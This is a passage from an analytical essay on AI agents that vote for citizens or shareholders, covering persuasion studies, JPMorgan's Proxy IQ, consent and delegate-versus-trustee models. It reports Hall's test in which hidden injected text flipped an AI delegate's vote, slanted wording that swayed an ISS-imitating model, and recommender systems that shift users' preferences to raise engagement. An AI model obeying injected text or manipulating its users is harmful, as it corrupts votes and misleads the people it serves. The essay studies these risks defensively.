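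A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces would not change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a model to an echo chamber, because the data give no reason to doubt it even when a different model would make fewer errors. Under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining leads to a single stable model, provided that people's behaviour doesn't respond too strongly to changes in the model. Their basic theory also assumes that a given model produces the same data each time it is deployed. The citizen in the table doesn't fit that assumption, because their view depends on earlier predictions. Any value on which citizen and system agree would be stable, so the original error permanently affects the value they settle on.

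An agent that changes citizens' views can still pass calibration tests. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that one can always efficiently find predictions that shape outcomes and still pass demanding calibration tests, but adds that such predictions are not always desirable. An agent could be right on 80% of the votes it casts with 80% confidence partly because it had talked citizens into them.

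### Objectives that reward influence

A citizen who is torn on housing policy might vote yes 60% of the time, so even the best agent would match only 60% of those votes. If the agent's explanations turn the citizen into a firm supporter who votes yes 95% of the time, the agent can match 95% without a better model of the citizen. Whether training rewards the agent for changing the citizen's views depends on what the system is trained to maximise.

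Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied the same incentive in software that chooses what users see. In tests on simulated users, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed preferences towards a single point more strongly than one that considered only the next click. The researchers compared both with a recommender that chose at random, which roughly represented how preferences would change without the system. By their measure of unwanted influence, the long-term system was 35% worse than the short-term one, which was 40% worse than one penalised for shifting preferences. They note that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice.

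*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general account. In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and scores the first one he is shown at −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, so he scores each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the total of Bob's scores will show him conspiracy theories whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Bob would have objected to this before his views changed, but he would be satisfied with it afterwards.

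The researchers compare eight possible objectives. The table applies five of them to voting agents.

| What the system maximises | What it could gain from |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the citizen's view at each vote, added up over years | Moving the citizen early towards views that are easy to predict |
| The citizen's approval at the end of the period | Persuading the citizen that its past votes were right |
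| Agreement with the views the citizen held at the start | Preventing or reversing changes of mind |
| Agreement on the next vote only | Influence that works at once, such as showing a prediction before asking |
| Agreement with the views the citizen would have had without the system | Pushing the citizen wherever those hypothetical views would score its actions highest |

Preserving people's starting views can lock them into those views. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining the system later may not help, because a person whose views it has fixed may ask for more of the same. They also propose allowing influence only if every version of the person, before and after, would prefer it to having no system. In some of their examples, the only system that meets this standard is one that does nothing.

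An incentive only matters if the system can act on it. A statistical model that fits past answers and casts votes silently can't persuade anyone, but an LLM can do so through the questions it picks, the way it explains measures, and what it learns over months about which messages lead to fewer corrections.

### Evidence from experiments

None of the experiments here tests a voting agent over years. Most measure participants' opinions before and after one conversation with an AI that is trying to persuade them, which is a stronger influence than showing them a prediction.

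Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, summarise an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. A smaller experiment concerned a real ballot measure, a Massachusetts initiative to legalise psychedelic drugs. It moved opinions by roughly 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. About 500 people took part, as Scientific American reports. Voters may have weaker views on an unfamiliar measure than on a presidential candidate, in which case voting agents would be dealing with exactly the questions on which people are easiest to move. (Participants knew that the AI would try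 to persuade them, which may have made them more guarded than the users of a trusted assistant.)

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. Its AI systems argued for positions on British policy in conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes. Among the 2,782 people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. For human persuaders, it had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after one month.

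These results are reassuring about a single conversation but less so about an agent that contacts its owner before every vote. Suppose a message moves a citizen's view by 3 points, a third of any shift remains when the next message arrives a month later, and the effects add up. The view would eventually settle at 1.5 points from its original position just before each message and 4.5 points just after. If the agent sends its message shortly before the vote, the 4.5-point shift is the relevant one.

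The length of an AI's messages also affects how persuasive they are. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages as short and slow as those of experienced debaters, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Under these limits, its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37. An agent that displays only "predicted vote: no" would probably persuade less than one that explains why, but the explanation lets a citizen spot mistakes.

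Other studies find smaller effects or no advantage for AI. In an experiment with 5,267 people, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that a chatbot was no more persuasive than a 30- to 60-second campaign video. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* measured shifts of 2.5 to 4 points and found no clear benefit from personalising messages. It's also hard to turn changes in opinion into votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points, but that the effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with the effects on behaviour.

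The closest evidence on defaults comes from a study of ready-made opinions, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 1,501 British adults wrote down political opinions. An AI then wrote its own version from each person's rating, notes or text, and the researchers asked them to edit it until it reflected their view. The participants edited only 23% of the versions, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI's text to their own in 63% of cases. Other people who read both texts judged the opinions in the AI versions to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale.

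The study measured what readers thought of the writers, so this doesn't prove that the writers changed their minds. But if an agent summarised a citizen's views and stored the approved summary, the resulting profile could be more extreme than the citizen intended. Schneier and Sanders also worry, in AI Frontiers, that people who come to believe the AI's version of their preferences could enter feedback loops that push them towards extreme views.

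### Remedies and their costs

Warnings are easy to add but appear to have little effect. Röttger and colleagues told some writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, and these writers edited the text no more often than others. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position didn't reliably help either. Training a separate model to select less distorting text reduced the distortion, but users then accepted the text less often.

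Asking citizens for their answer before showing them a prediction works better in principle, because they can't react to a prediction they haven't seen. Schneier and Sanders suggest that a proxy guess its owner's response to a new question and then check it. The system should record its guess, get the citizen's answer, and only then reveal the guess. However, citizens then have to form an opinion themselves, which is the work they hoped to avoid. Earlier predictions may also have influenced them already.

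To catch changes of mind it would otherwise miss, an agent could ask a citizen about a random 5% of the measures on which it is confident of their view. A citizen with 40 such measures a year would get only two extra questions. In an electorate of a million, about 50,000 people would receive a question on each measure, enough to detect a general shift in opinion if most of them replied. Random questions protect individuals less well. If two of the 40 measures concern energy, a citizen who changes their mind about nuclear power would wait ten years on average for an energy question. Asking more often shortens the wait but takes more of the citizen's time.

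Old answers could also lose weight gradually. With a half-life of two years, an answer would count for half as much after two years and an eighth as much after six. Citizens with stable views would have to answer the same questions again, or their predictions would depend more on other people's answers. The oldest answers may be the only record of what a citizen thought before using the agent, so the system should keep them as a baseline for detecting drift even after it stops using them to predict votes.

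Excluding machine-cast votes from training prevents the false confidence in the three-position example. To do this, the system must label each entry in the profile as an answer given before a prediction, an answer given after one, or a vote the agent cast alone. The model then has less data, and the data come disproportionately from engaged citizens and from measures on which the agent was unsure. Random re-asking can correct some of this imbalance. Excluding the agent's votes does not correct human answers that its predictions have already influenced.

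Measuring how much the agent changes people's views requires a control group. Comparing citizens who receive different predictions isn't enough, because their existing politics affect both the prediction and their later opinions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the use of a predictive model as an intervention, much like a treatment in a medical trial. Operators could therefore choose at random which citizens see the agent's predictions about them. They would need about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 54% support at the usual 5% significance level.

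The system should also make predictions for the control group but keep them hidden. If its errors go in different directions for different citizens, average opinion may be the same in both groups even though everyone who sees a prediction moves towards it. Researchers could detect this by checking whether people who saw their predictions moved closer to them than people in the control group moved to their hidden ones. The control group would have to go without part of the service, and because ballots are secret, researchers would have to measure opinions in surveys. They would also probably underestimate the total influence, because people in the control group talk to people who use the full service.

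## Where do machines already vote for people, and who can steer them?

An agent can change its owner's views without anyone intending it to. But once software influences votes that matter, some people will try to influence the software on purpose. The most evidence comes from shareholder voting, because large investors already use AI there.

### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

Shareholders vote on a company's directors, its executives' pay and proposals from other shareholders. Many vote by proxy, which means that someone else casts the vote on their authority. When people invest through a fund, the fund's manager usually votes the shares. Managers face thousands of meetings a year, so many rely on proxy advisers, firms that research each proposal and recommend a vote. By some estimates, two of them, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have about 90% of the market, according to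 Mondaq's *Will Curbs On Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?*

In January 2026, news broke that JPMorgan's asset-management arm was replacing proxy advisers with an in-house AI platform called Proxy IQ. *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares*, a Business Times article that relies on an unnamed source, describes a platform that assists with voting and analyses data on more than 3,000 annual meetings, though the headline could suggest that the AI votes. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) mentions recommendations to portfolio managers, who run the individual funds.

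The company's own documents support the more modest description. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) describes a voting tool that "supports" staff, and AI that helps them assess company filings and summarise research on more than 3,000 US meetings. Since 1 April 2026, the company has used no proxy adviser's research on US companies, except where a conflict of interest or a regulation obliges it to hand over the vote. It still plans to add vote submission to its own system.

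J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) set out who decides.

| Kind of vote | Who decides |
|---|---|
| A published guideline prescribes the vote | The guideline applies unless staff override it |
| The guidelines call for a case-by-case decision | A proxy administrator with specialist staff, or portfolio managers if the administrator escalates it |
| The company has a material conflict of interest | Possibly an outside voting service |
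| Only certain index-tracking funds hold the shares | Possibly an outside voting service |

JPMorgan's staff, not its AI, make the final choice in all of these cases, but they have little time for each one. In 2025, the company voted on 100,672 proposals and ended the year with 31 stewardship specialists, or about 13 proposals per specialist every working day. Portfolio managers share the work and many proposals are routine, so this doesn't prove that staff simply approve what the software suggests. Still, people who decide that many votes depend heavily on summaries, and a summary that omits the main objection to a proposal can change how they vote.

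The 2026 voting season doesn't show whether Proxy IQ changed any results. Randall (2026), in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, reports data from Broadridge, a company that processes shareholder votes. Average support for shareholder proposals rose from 24.3% to 27.9%, while the number of environmental and social proposals put to a vote fell by 47%. These figures cover the whole market and don't separate out AI-informed votes. Average support can also rise without anyone voting differently if weaker proposals drop out. If one proposal has 10% support and another has 40%, the average is 25%, but it is 40% if only the second is put to a vote.

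### Standing instructions for small investors

Pass-through voting is closer to a voting agent because it acts on the wishes of individual investors. Usually, the investor picks a voting policy from a menu, such as one focused on environmental and social goals or one based on religious principles. The fund then votes the investor's share of its holdings according to that policy. The choice is a standing instruction, so the fund treats the investor's later silence as consent.

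A citizen could give a similar instruction to follow one party's recommendation on every ballot measure. This would be less personal than a prediction from a profile, but much easier to check, because anyone can compare the vote with the party's published recommendation.

According to Randall, more than 900 funds offered pass-through voting in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier, and more than 400,000 investors had enrolled. However, *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* reports that only 2% of eligible investors joined a pilot run by the fund company Vanguard. People who don't have time to vote may also not have time to choose a voting policy.

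The paper proposes giving each investor a personal AI representative instead of a menu. An LLM would estimate the probability π that the investor supports a proposal, based on their stated preferences. The fund would weight each estimate by v, the investor's share of the money in the fund, and add up the results:

Estimated support = Σ vπ.

Suppose three investors own 55%, 25% and 20% of a fund, and their probabilities of supporting a proposal are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8. Estimated support is then 0.22 + 0.225 + 0.16, or 60.5%. If the system first rounds each probability to a yes or a no, support falls to 45%, because the largest investor counts as a full no. The researchers allow either method. They also let the fund either split its votes in proportion to the estimate or cast them all with the majority, so the manager would retain considerable power.

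Investors would be told of each decision and the reasons for it, and could correct their representative. The researchers hope the models will eventually predict how investors would vote if they had much more time and knowledge. As with Lavi's lawyer-like delegate, no real vote could then show whether a prediction was right.

No fund has adopted this research proposal, and the researchers call for pilots with asset managers. They worry that AI representatives could reinforce existing biases or all move in the same direction, as automated traders did in the "flash crash" of 2010. Yet they also describe LLM representatives as "incorruptible", which is hard to reconcile with the tests below.

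### Agents in online organisations

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is an online body whose members usually vote with blockchain tokens, often on how to spend shared funds. Turnout tends to be low. New proposals arrive every month, and someone with few tokens has little chance of affecting the result.

The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, wants to address this with AI twins that vote for members. The political scientist Andrew Hall writes in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* that NEAR is still building these delegates. In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed that each member have a personal agent that votes for them and asks them when it is unsure. This agent would work much like a voting agent with a confirmation threshold, but it is only a proposal.

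DAOs would be a convenient place to try such agents. Members vote by signing with a digital key, so software that holds the key can vote on its own. But the results would need careful interpretation, because in most DAOs a person with more tokens has more votes.

### Advice from chatbots

Far more people ask AI how to vote than let it vote for them. Before the UK's local elections in May 2026, one in seven voters said they were open to using a chatbot to help them decide, and nearly 5% had already used one, according to Erikson. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to use chatbot advice for the October 2025 election. Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer estimate that one in five Americans ask ChatGPT for political advice.

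These surveys asked about different things. People who are open to advice may not plan to use it, and political advice can cover much more than how to vote. None of the figures measures willingness to let an AI vote for them. People can also ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but a voting agent that acts without asking gives them no chance to reject a bad choice.

### Hall's tests

Hall built two AI advisers to find out how well they worked and how easily he could manipulate them. Neither cast a real vote.

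The first was a personal delegate based on Claude Opus 4.5. Hall worked with Claude to write an overview of his views on corporate governance, including his preference for transparency and his scepticism about concentrated power. He then gave the delegate a controversial proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting no, for reasons that Hall recognised as his own. The result is encouraging, but it is a single case, and Hall doesn't mention recording his own answer before he saw the recommendation.

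Hall then added text to the proposal that a human reader would not see. It contained false claims about who supported the proposal and instructions on how the AI delegate should vote. The delegate switched its vote to yes. Hall notes that advanced models often, but not always, detect this kind of manipulation.

The other adviser, based on Claude Sonnet 4, imitated ISS. Hall gave it instructions that summarised the firm's principles, then compared its recommendations on 35 real shareholder proposals with ISS's positions. With the right instructions, its recommendations matched ISS's positions on more than 90% of the proposals.

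This is at least 32 of the 35, but the sample is small. If the number was exactly 32, the agreement rate over many similar proposals could plausibly be from about 77% to 97%. Hall also doesn't report how often ISS opposed the proposals. If it opposed 30 of them, an adviser that always recommended voting no would have agreed with ISS 86% of the time. And a firm that applies published principles to standard types of proposal is probably easier to imitate than a citizen deciding on an unfamiliar law.

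Agreement also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. For example, it changed noticeably when Hall emphasized "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability". If he chose the final wording by its score on the same 35 proposals, that wording would probably do worse on new ones.

The model instructed to imitate ISS was harder to manipulate than one without those instructions, but Hall still succeeded with a proposal that Disney report on its diversity programmes. ISS had opposed the real proposal, as did the model at first. When Hall added a visible section presenting the subject as a priority for large investors, the model changed its recommendation to yes. He concedes that such a section would look out of place in a real shareholder proposal. Because Hall was looking for weaknesses, his results show that manipulation is possible but provide little evidence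 of how often it would work.

Hall presents JPMorgan's decision as the deployment of AI voting for $7 trillion in assets, which overstates it. J.P. Morgan Asset Management managed $4.3 trillion at the end of 2025, of which about $1.3 trillion was in equities, and its published rules leave the decisions to people. (Hall discloses consulting income from Meta and from a16z crypto, an investor in blockchain projects.)

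### The author of the measure

Every voting agent will read the text of a ballot measure. Authors have always chosen flattering words, but testing them on people is slow and expensive. With voting agents, an author could try hundreds of versions on the same models that will later cast the votes, then submit the most successful one. Hall imagines a Californian housing measure in 2028 whose authors do this. Mondaq suggests that companies, too, may need to refine the documents they send to shareholders, partly because AI models could be reading them. Writing clearly for a machine does no harm in itself, but the same methods can produce misleading text.

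A confirmation threshold offers little protection, because successful manipulation can make the model more confident. Under the earlier formula, P(yes) = s(a(t − b)), with a = 2, a citizen at position t = 1 has a 73% chance of voting yes on a measure at b = 0.5. If slanted wording leads the model to place the measure at 0.25, its estimate rises to 82%. With a threshold of 80%, the agent would ask the citizen about the neutrally worded measure but vote yes on the slanted version without asking. Buterin's agent would have the same weakness if it asked only when it was unsure.

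A measure's author could change a close result by misleading a small share of agents. Suppose 48% of citizens support a measure, 60% of citizens on each side use agents, and the agents would otherwise vote as their citizens would. Opponents' agents then cast 31.2% of all votes, and switching about one in sixteen of those votes produces a tie. When many agents share a model, a single wording could switch all their votes.

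Hidden text is the easiest part of the problem to solve for public votes. Election officials could remove anything a human reader can't see and give every agent the same plain-text version of the measure. Slanted but visible wording is harder. Hall suggests instructing the AI to judge what a proposal would require and to ignore claims about who supports it. He also wants users warned when small changes in wording would change the recommendation.

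A voting agent could do this automatically by reading several neutral rewordings of the measure and asking the citizen whenever its answer varied. But the software that produces the rewordings might repeat the slant or drop an important legal detail. Publishing the final text weeks before the vote would let opponents and researchers also test it on the common models, although the author would still have the advantage of choosing the wording after seeing how the models respond.

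Gudiño-Rosero used data from a 2023 British experiment to study how the success of similar attacks on AI-mediated deliberation varied with the balance of opinion and the rhetoric used. Gudiño-Rosero concluded that a defence combining attack detection, structured records of opinions and training in reasoning made the models more robust.

### The provider

The provider of a voting agent chooses its model and writes its standard instructions. Hall's experience with the ISS imitation suggests that a few words in those instructions can change votes even when the proposals stay the same. In a referendum, a provider could change the instructions overnight, and thousands of agents might vote differently even though no citizen had edited their profile.

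Providers could have commercial or political reasons to do this. Erikson points out that OpenAI has tested advertising in ChatGPT, and that chatbots could include sponsored political content in their answers. An owner could also promote a favoured party. She adds that American companies own many of the popular chatbots, so the US government could use orders or legislation to interfere in other countries' elections.

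JPMorgan's guidelines show one way to limit this discretion. A committee that includes investment, legal, compliance and risk staff must approve them at least once a year, and staff must keep records when they override a prescribed vote. A public authority could similarly require providers to publish an agent's instructions and to leave both the instructions and the model unchanged from the start of a referendum campaign until the vote. Published instructions would not reveal the leanings a model acquired in training, so testers would have to run the agent on many sample profiles, as the Dutch data protection authority did with chatbots. Erikson proposes independent audits of chatbots' voting advice and of the company policies behind it, carried out by universities or civil society organisations where no suitable public body exists.

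Protecting an agent from manipulation by a measure's drafters can increase the provider's power. The ISS imitation resisted manipulation better than a model without ISS's principles, which suggests that detailed instructions make an agent less dependent on how a measure is worded. But the more an agent's vote depends on its instructions, the more influence whoever writes them has over that vote. Citizens could write their own instructions, as Hall did for his personal delegate, but many would probably keep the provider's default.

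### A few firms with most of the voters

Proxy advisers are a precedent for the concentration of voting influence in a few firms. Hall cites research suggesting that a recommendation from ISS might move the result by 20 percentage points. In a speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026), Brian Daly, who directs the investment management division of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, criticised the advisers as a "small oligopoly" able to influence companies without buying a share. The dispute is also political. Shareholder advocacy groups reject the charge that the two main firms promote liberal causes, according to The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes With Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*.

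Daly accepts that his own agency helped create the situation. Investment managers came to believe they had to vote on everything, and that following a proxy adviser would protect them from regulators. The market for voting agents could become concentrated in a similar way if governments allowed only certified agents and few companies could afford certification.

Hall imagines a market in which three AI systems control 80% of shareholder votes. Campaigners could study those three models and write for them instead of persuading millions of shareholders. The owner of a popular model would have more direct influence. If one model voted on behalf of 40% of citizens and its owner changed 5% of those votes from no to yes, the yes share would rise by two percentage points.

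So far, AI may be making shareholder voting less concentrated. JPMorgan has stopped using proxy advisers, and Wells Fargo has replaced the proxy adviser ISS with an internal platform that uses Broadridge's technology. EIN Presswire's *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons*, a commentary, predicts that AI will make it easier for investment companies to write a separate voting policy for each fund. JPMorgan already lets its portfolio managers vote differently from one another, and in 2025 they split their votes on 2,198 proposals, about 2% of the total.

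Different policies would still produce correlated errors if the same few language models interpreted them. Hall recommends that AI companies offer models with a range of political leanings so that people can choose one that reflects their values. A stronger safeguard against shared errors would be for each agent to consult two independently developed models and ask the citizen when the models disagreed, because an attacker would then have to mislead both.

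### What transfers to public votes

Shareholder voting resembles a referendum in that many people have a say on proposals they haven't read, but AI representation is easier to justify for shareholders. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* argues that small investors participate so little that AI could increase their influence even if it did all the work of voting. In Switzerland, where most citizens take part in at least some ballots, an agent could also replace votes that people would have cast themselves. Investors who dislike how a fund votes can move their money, whereas citizens are bound by the law that passes.

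JPMorgan can also record how and why it voted for its clients, and give clients its voting record on request. A secret ballot rules out keeping an equally open record for each citizen.

Human confirmation is the defence that transfers best. Hall recommends treating AI as one adviser among several, and after his tests he decided not to let his delegate vote unsupervised. Confirmation would let the citizen compare an agent's advice with other sources, though it wouldn't prevent a manipulated agent from giving bad advice.

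Checking an agent's suggested votes is also far less work for a citizen than for an investment company. Switzerland holds about ten federal votes a year, while each of JPMorgan's specialists would have to deal with more than that in a day. Cantonal and municipal measures add to the citizen's load, and in November 2024 California's voters faced ten statewide propositions and a 128-page official guide. But checking ten suggested votes takes much less time than reading the guide, so saving time is not a strong reason to let the agent vote without asking unless the number of measures grows considerably.

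## Does a citizen who lets a machine vote still govern themselves?

A perfect voting agent would always cast the vote its citizen would have cast, would be impossible to manipulate, and would not affect what the citizen thinks. If every agent were like this, each referendum would have the same result as if the citizens with agents had voted themselves. If citizens still lost something by using such an agent, better predictions would not restore it.

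### The missing authorisation

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, argues that citizens who let an AI system make all of their country's policy would lose some of their autonomy as a group, because they would no longer authorise the decisions they live under. He imagines such a system, Landru, which uses data on what the population wants. He thinks the citizens would lose this autonomy even if Landru's policies were better than the politicians' and at least as close to public opinion, and even if the citizens had agreed in a referendum to defer to it.

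His main example is an assistant who orders new furniture before the employer has asked for it. The employer could reasonably feel wronged, even if they would have made the same request a day later. The equivalent in voting is someone who finds their flatmate's blank postal ballot, fills it in exactly as the flatmate would have, and posts it. The flatmate hasn't voted, even though the count is the same as if they had.

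How much this matters depends on what autonomy is, and Slater distinguishes three kinds of account. For Gerald Dworkin, people are autonomous if their preferences are authentically their own, and a perfect agent acts on exactly those preferences. For Joseph Raz, people must decide the course of their own lives, so an agent's vote would be compatible with autonomy only if the citizen had chosen to delegate it. Kantian accounts, in which people use their own reason to give themselves laws, are the hardest to satisfy because the citizen hasn't reasoned about the measure.

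One reply is that citizens can authorise the system in advance, as they would a human proxy, and withdraw that authorisation whenever they like. The second half of Slater's example supports this. If the employer has told the assistant to make a wide range of decisions, including important ones, the assistant wrongs nobody by making them. Slater adds that the employer might still feel that something is missing, but this is a much weaker complaint, and many people would accept the loss in exchange for more free time.

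Slater would let AI help draft policies as long as the community then authorises them, perhaps by a vote, and understands them well enough to do so. This solution isn't available when an AI agent automates the vote. The authorisation then has to come from the citizen's instruction to the agent, so a great deal depends on how the citizen gave that instruction.

### Uninformed, habitual and default consent

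A citizen who switches on an agent today agrees to votes on measures that nobody has written yet. So does anyone who appoints a human proxy with general powers, so ignorance of future measures can't by itself invalidate consent. But people usually know their proxy well and can guess how they would handle a surprise. To know an agent equally well, a citizen would need to know how often it is right on different kinds of measure, what it does when its confidence is low, and who writes its instructions. Narrower consent would require less knowledge. A citizen could, for example, hand over votes on municipal building projects and keep those on constitutional amendments.

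Habit is a harder problem, because revocable consent only protects people who would notice a reason to revoke it. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether people supervise an agent that speaks for them. It describes a public website of the same name where AI agents join political and other discussions on behalf of their users. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and can then join discussions without involving them. Users can edit or withdraw whatever the agent submits, and a weekly email shows them the recent action that software has picked as most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one.

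The other 83 may have been satisfied, may never have looked, or may not have cared about discussions that had no legal effect. A voting agent would leave the same doubt, since ten years without an objection could mean that the citizen approves of its votes or has forgotten it exists. An authorisation that lapsed every two years, or after the citizen had ignored several notices in a row, would help because the agent would stop voting for people who had stopped paying attention.

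If a government gave everyone a voting agent and let them opt out, it would not have their consent, even if the agents predicted their votes perfectly. The agents would act before citizens had agreed to it, and the chance to object is not the same as authorisation. Default enrolment would bring in more people who never fill in forms, but higher turnout doesn't show that those people authorised anything.

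### Choices that don't exist yet

Even the perfect prediction assumed so far would not determine how an agent should vote, because a citizen's choice can depend on how they reach it. A citizen might vote no on a new tram line after ten minutes with the official booklet, but yes after an evening's argument with the neighbours. An agent could predict both votes correctly, and someone would still have to decide which one it should cast. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) emphasise that the context of a decision shapes people's preferences, and that polls and similar methods seldom capture those preferences objectively. They see AI as a tool for discovering where people might agree, and warn against using it to make binding decisions.

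Sometimes a citizen may have no preference until they decide. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026, in the philosophy journal *Synthese*) assumes that AI works under ideal conditions and asks when it can help people choose rationally. In an easy choice, a person's values already rank the options, so a good prediction saves time and may improve the decision. In a hard choice, the options are what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls "on a par". Neither is better, but they aren't equally good either, because they offer different kinds of value.

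A citizen who cares about both the climate and the landscape could face a hard choice in a referendum on flooding an alpine valley for a hydroelectric dam. One sign that the options are on a par is that a small improvement to one, such as a slightly cheaper dam, doesn't settle the matter, whereas it would if they were exactly equal. In Chang's account, the citizen can commit to one side and so create a new reason to favour it, for example by resolving to be someone who accepts local losses for the sake of the climate. They can also "drift", picking a side without committing to it.

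An agent can't commit to a side on the citizen's behalf. It might be able to forecast which side the citizen would commit to, but the citizen has no preference yet for the vote to express. Even if the agent cast the vote that the citizen would have cast, the citizen would never have formed the reason for it.

Hard choices are also difficult to detect. Villiger points out that someone who commits to tennis when it is on a par with football will choose tennis again next time, just like someone who always preferred it. Similarly, if a citizen once committed to saving a valley, their profile would show that they rank landscape above energy. The agent would vote against the next dam with high confidence, so a confirmation threshold wouldn't stop it. Villiger suggests programming AI systems to flag choices in which different kinds of value conflict, neither value dominates, and several explanations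 fit the person's behaviour equally well. A voting agent could ask the citizen about every such measure, however confident its prediction.

It's hard to say how many measures this would cover. Villiger expects parity mainly in life-altering decisions, such as the choice between two careers. Votes on assisted dying or military service are better candidates for parity than a vote on shop opening hours, which is probably an easy choice for most people.

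Villiger's third category is the transformative choice. People who have never had a child can't know what parenthood would be like for them, and becoming a parent may change what they value. A vote to leave a political union might be similar for some citizens. This is a reason to distrust an agent that claims to know what would be best for the citizen, but not a reason to vote in person, because the citizen lacks the knowledge too. The agent would have to rely on how similar people fared or on how the citizen behaved in other situations, and Villiger argues that neither reveals the citizen's own values about the new experience. Even a perfect forecast of how those values would change wouldn't determine how much weight to give the present values and the future ones.

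### The patient who can't be asked

Medical ethicists have debated a similar proposal for more than a decade. When a patient is unconscious, relatives often have to guess which treatment the patient would want, and they often guess wrong. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would infer the patient's wishes from surveys of similar people. Critics replied that a decision based on group statistics doesn't respect the patient as an individual, even if it is accurate.

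Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a personalised predictor, a language model fine-tuned on data from or about the patient. They cite an early prototype by other researchers that was right up to 70.6% of the time, at least as often as human surrogates are typically estimated to be. Villiger doubts that using personal data resolves the critics' objections. He argues that a patient's emails and posts predict nothing by themselves, so the model has to combine them with a generalisation, which usually comes from other people. A voting agent's preference model also depends on other people's answers.

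The medical case for prediction depends on two facts that don't hold for most voters. Someone has to decide about the patient's treatment, whereas a referendum can go ahead without a particular citizen's vote. The patient also can't answer questions. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that this means nobody can be certain whether a prediction was right. A voter can say what they want before the vote and whether the prediction was right afterwards. Prediction therefore mostly saves a voter time, while it may be the only way to take a patient's wishes into account.

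The advance directive, in which people record their treatment wishes while they are still able to, is a better model for voting. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues that even a highly accurate prediction only indicates what a patient would probably want, while a directive is an act of self-determination that authorises others to act. A citizen who writes "vote against every increase in fuel tax" does something similar. Earp and colleagues also mention a suggestion that a predictor could draft a directive for a person to edit and approve in advance, much like a suggested vote that the citizen has to confirm.

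Instructions can go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A patient who has lost capacity can't revise a directive, but a voting agent can check with its citizen whether an instruction still stands.

### Delegates and trustees

So far, the ideal agent has been one that votes exactly as its citizen would. Political theorists call such a representative a delegate. A trustee instead judges what is in people's interests and may vote against their stated wishes. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would betray them. The Geneva twin is a delegate, while Lavi's lawyer-like agent has some of a trustee's discretion.

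Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and a smaller model from each company. GPT-4o first invented biographies for 100 Americans with varied backgrounds. The reported results cover ten contested proposals, on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and five on which experts largely agree, such as the need to limit carbon emissions. As a delegate, the model predicted how each person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes or a no would be for that person over time. In one version, it gave each option a score u from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the researchers added up the scores:

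U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅.

The trustee votes for the option with the higher total. The number α, between 0 and 1, determines how much the future counts. For example, a fuel tax might score 40, 45, 55, 60, 65 and 70 for a commuter, and the status quo 50 in every period. If α is 1, yes wins by 335 to 300. If α is 0.5, no wins by 98.4 to 90.0. The same estimates about the same person lead to opposite votes, and no amount of data about the commuter's future can determine the right α. (The other version used one short-term and one long-term score, with adjustable weights.)

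The researchers also prompted each model for its own position, without giving it a biography. The table shows what share of the votes on the contested proposals matched that position.

| Votes | As delegate | As trustee focused on the long term |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Republican profiles | 19% | 62% |
| Democratic profiles | 92% | 86% |
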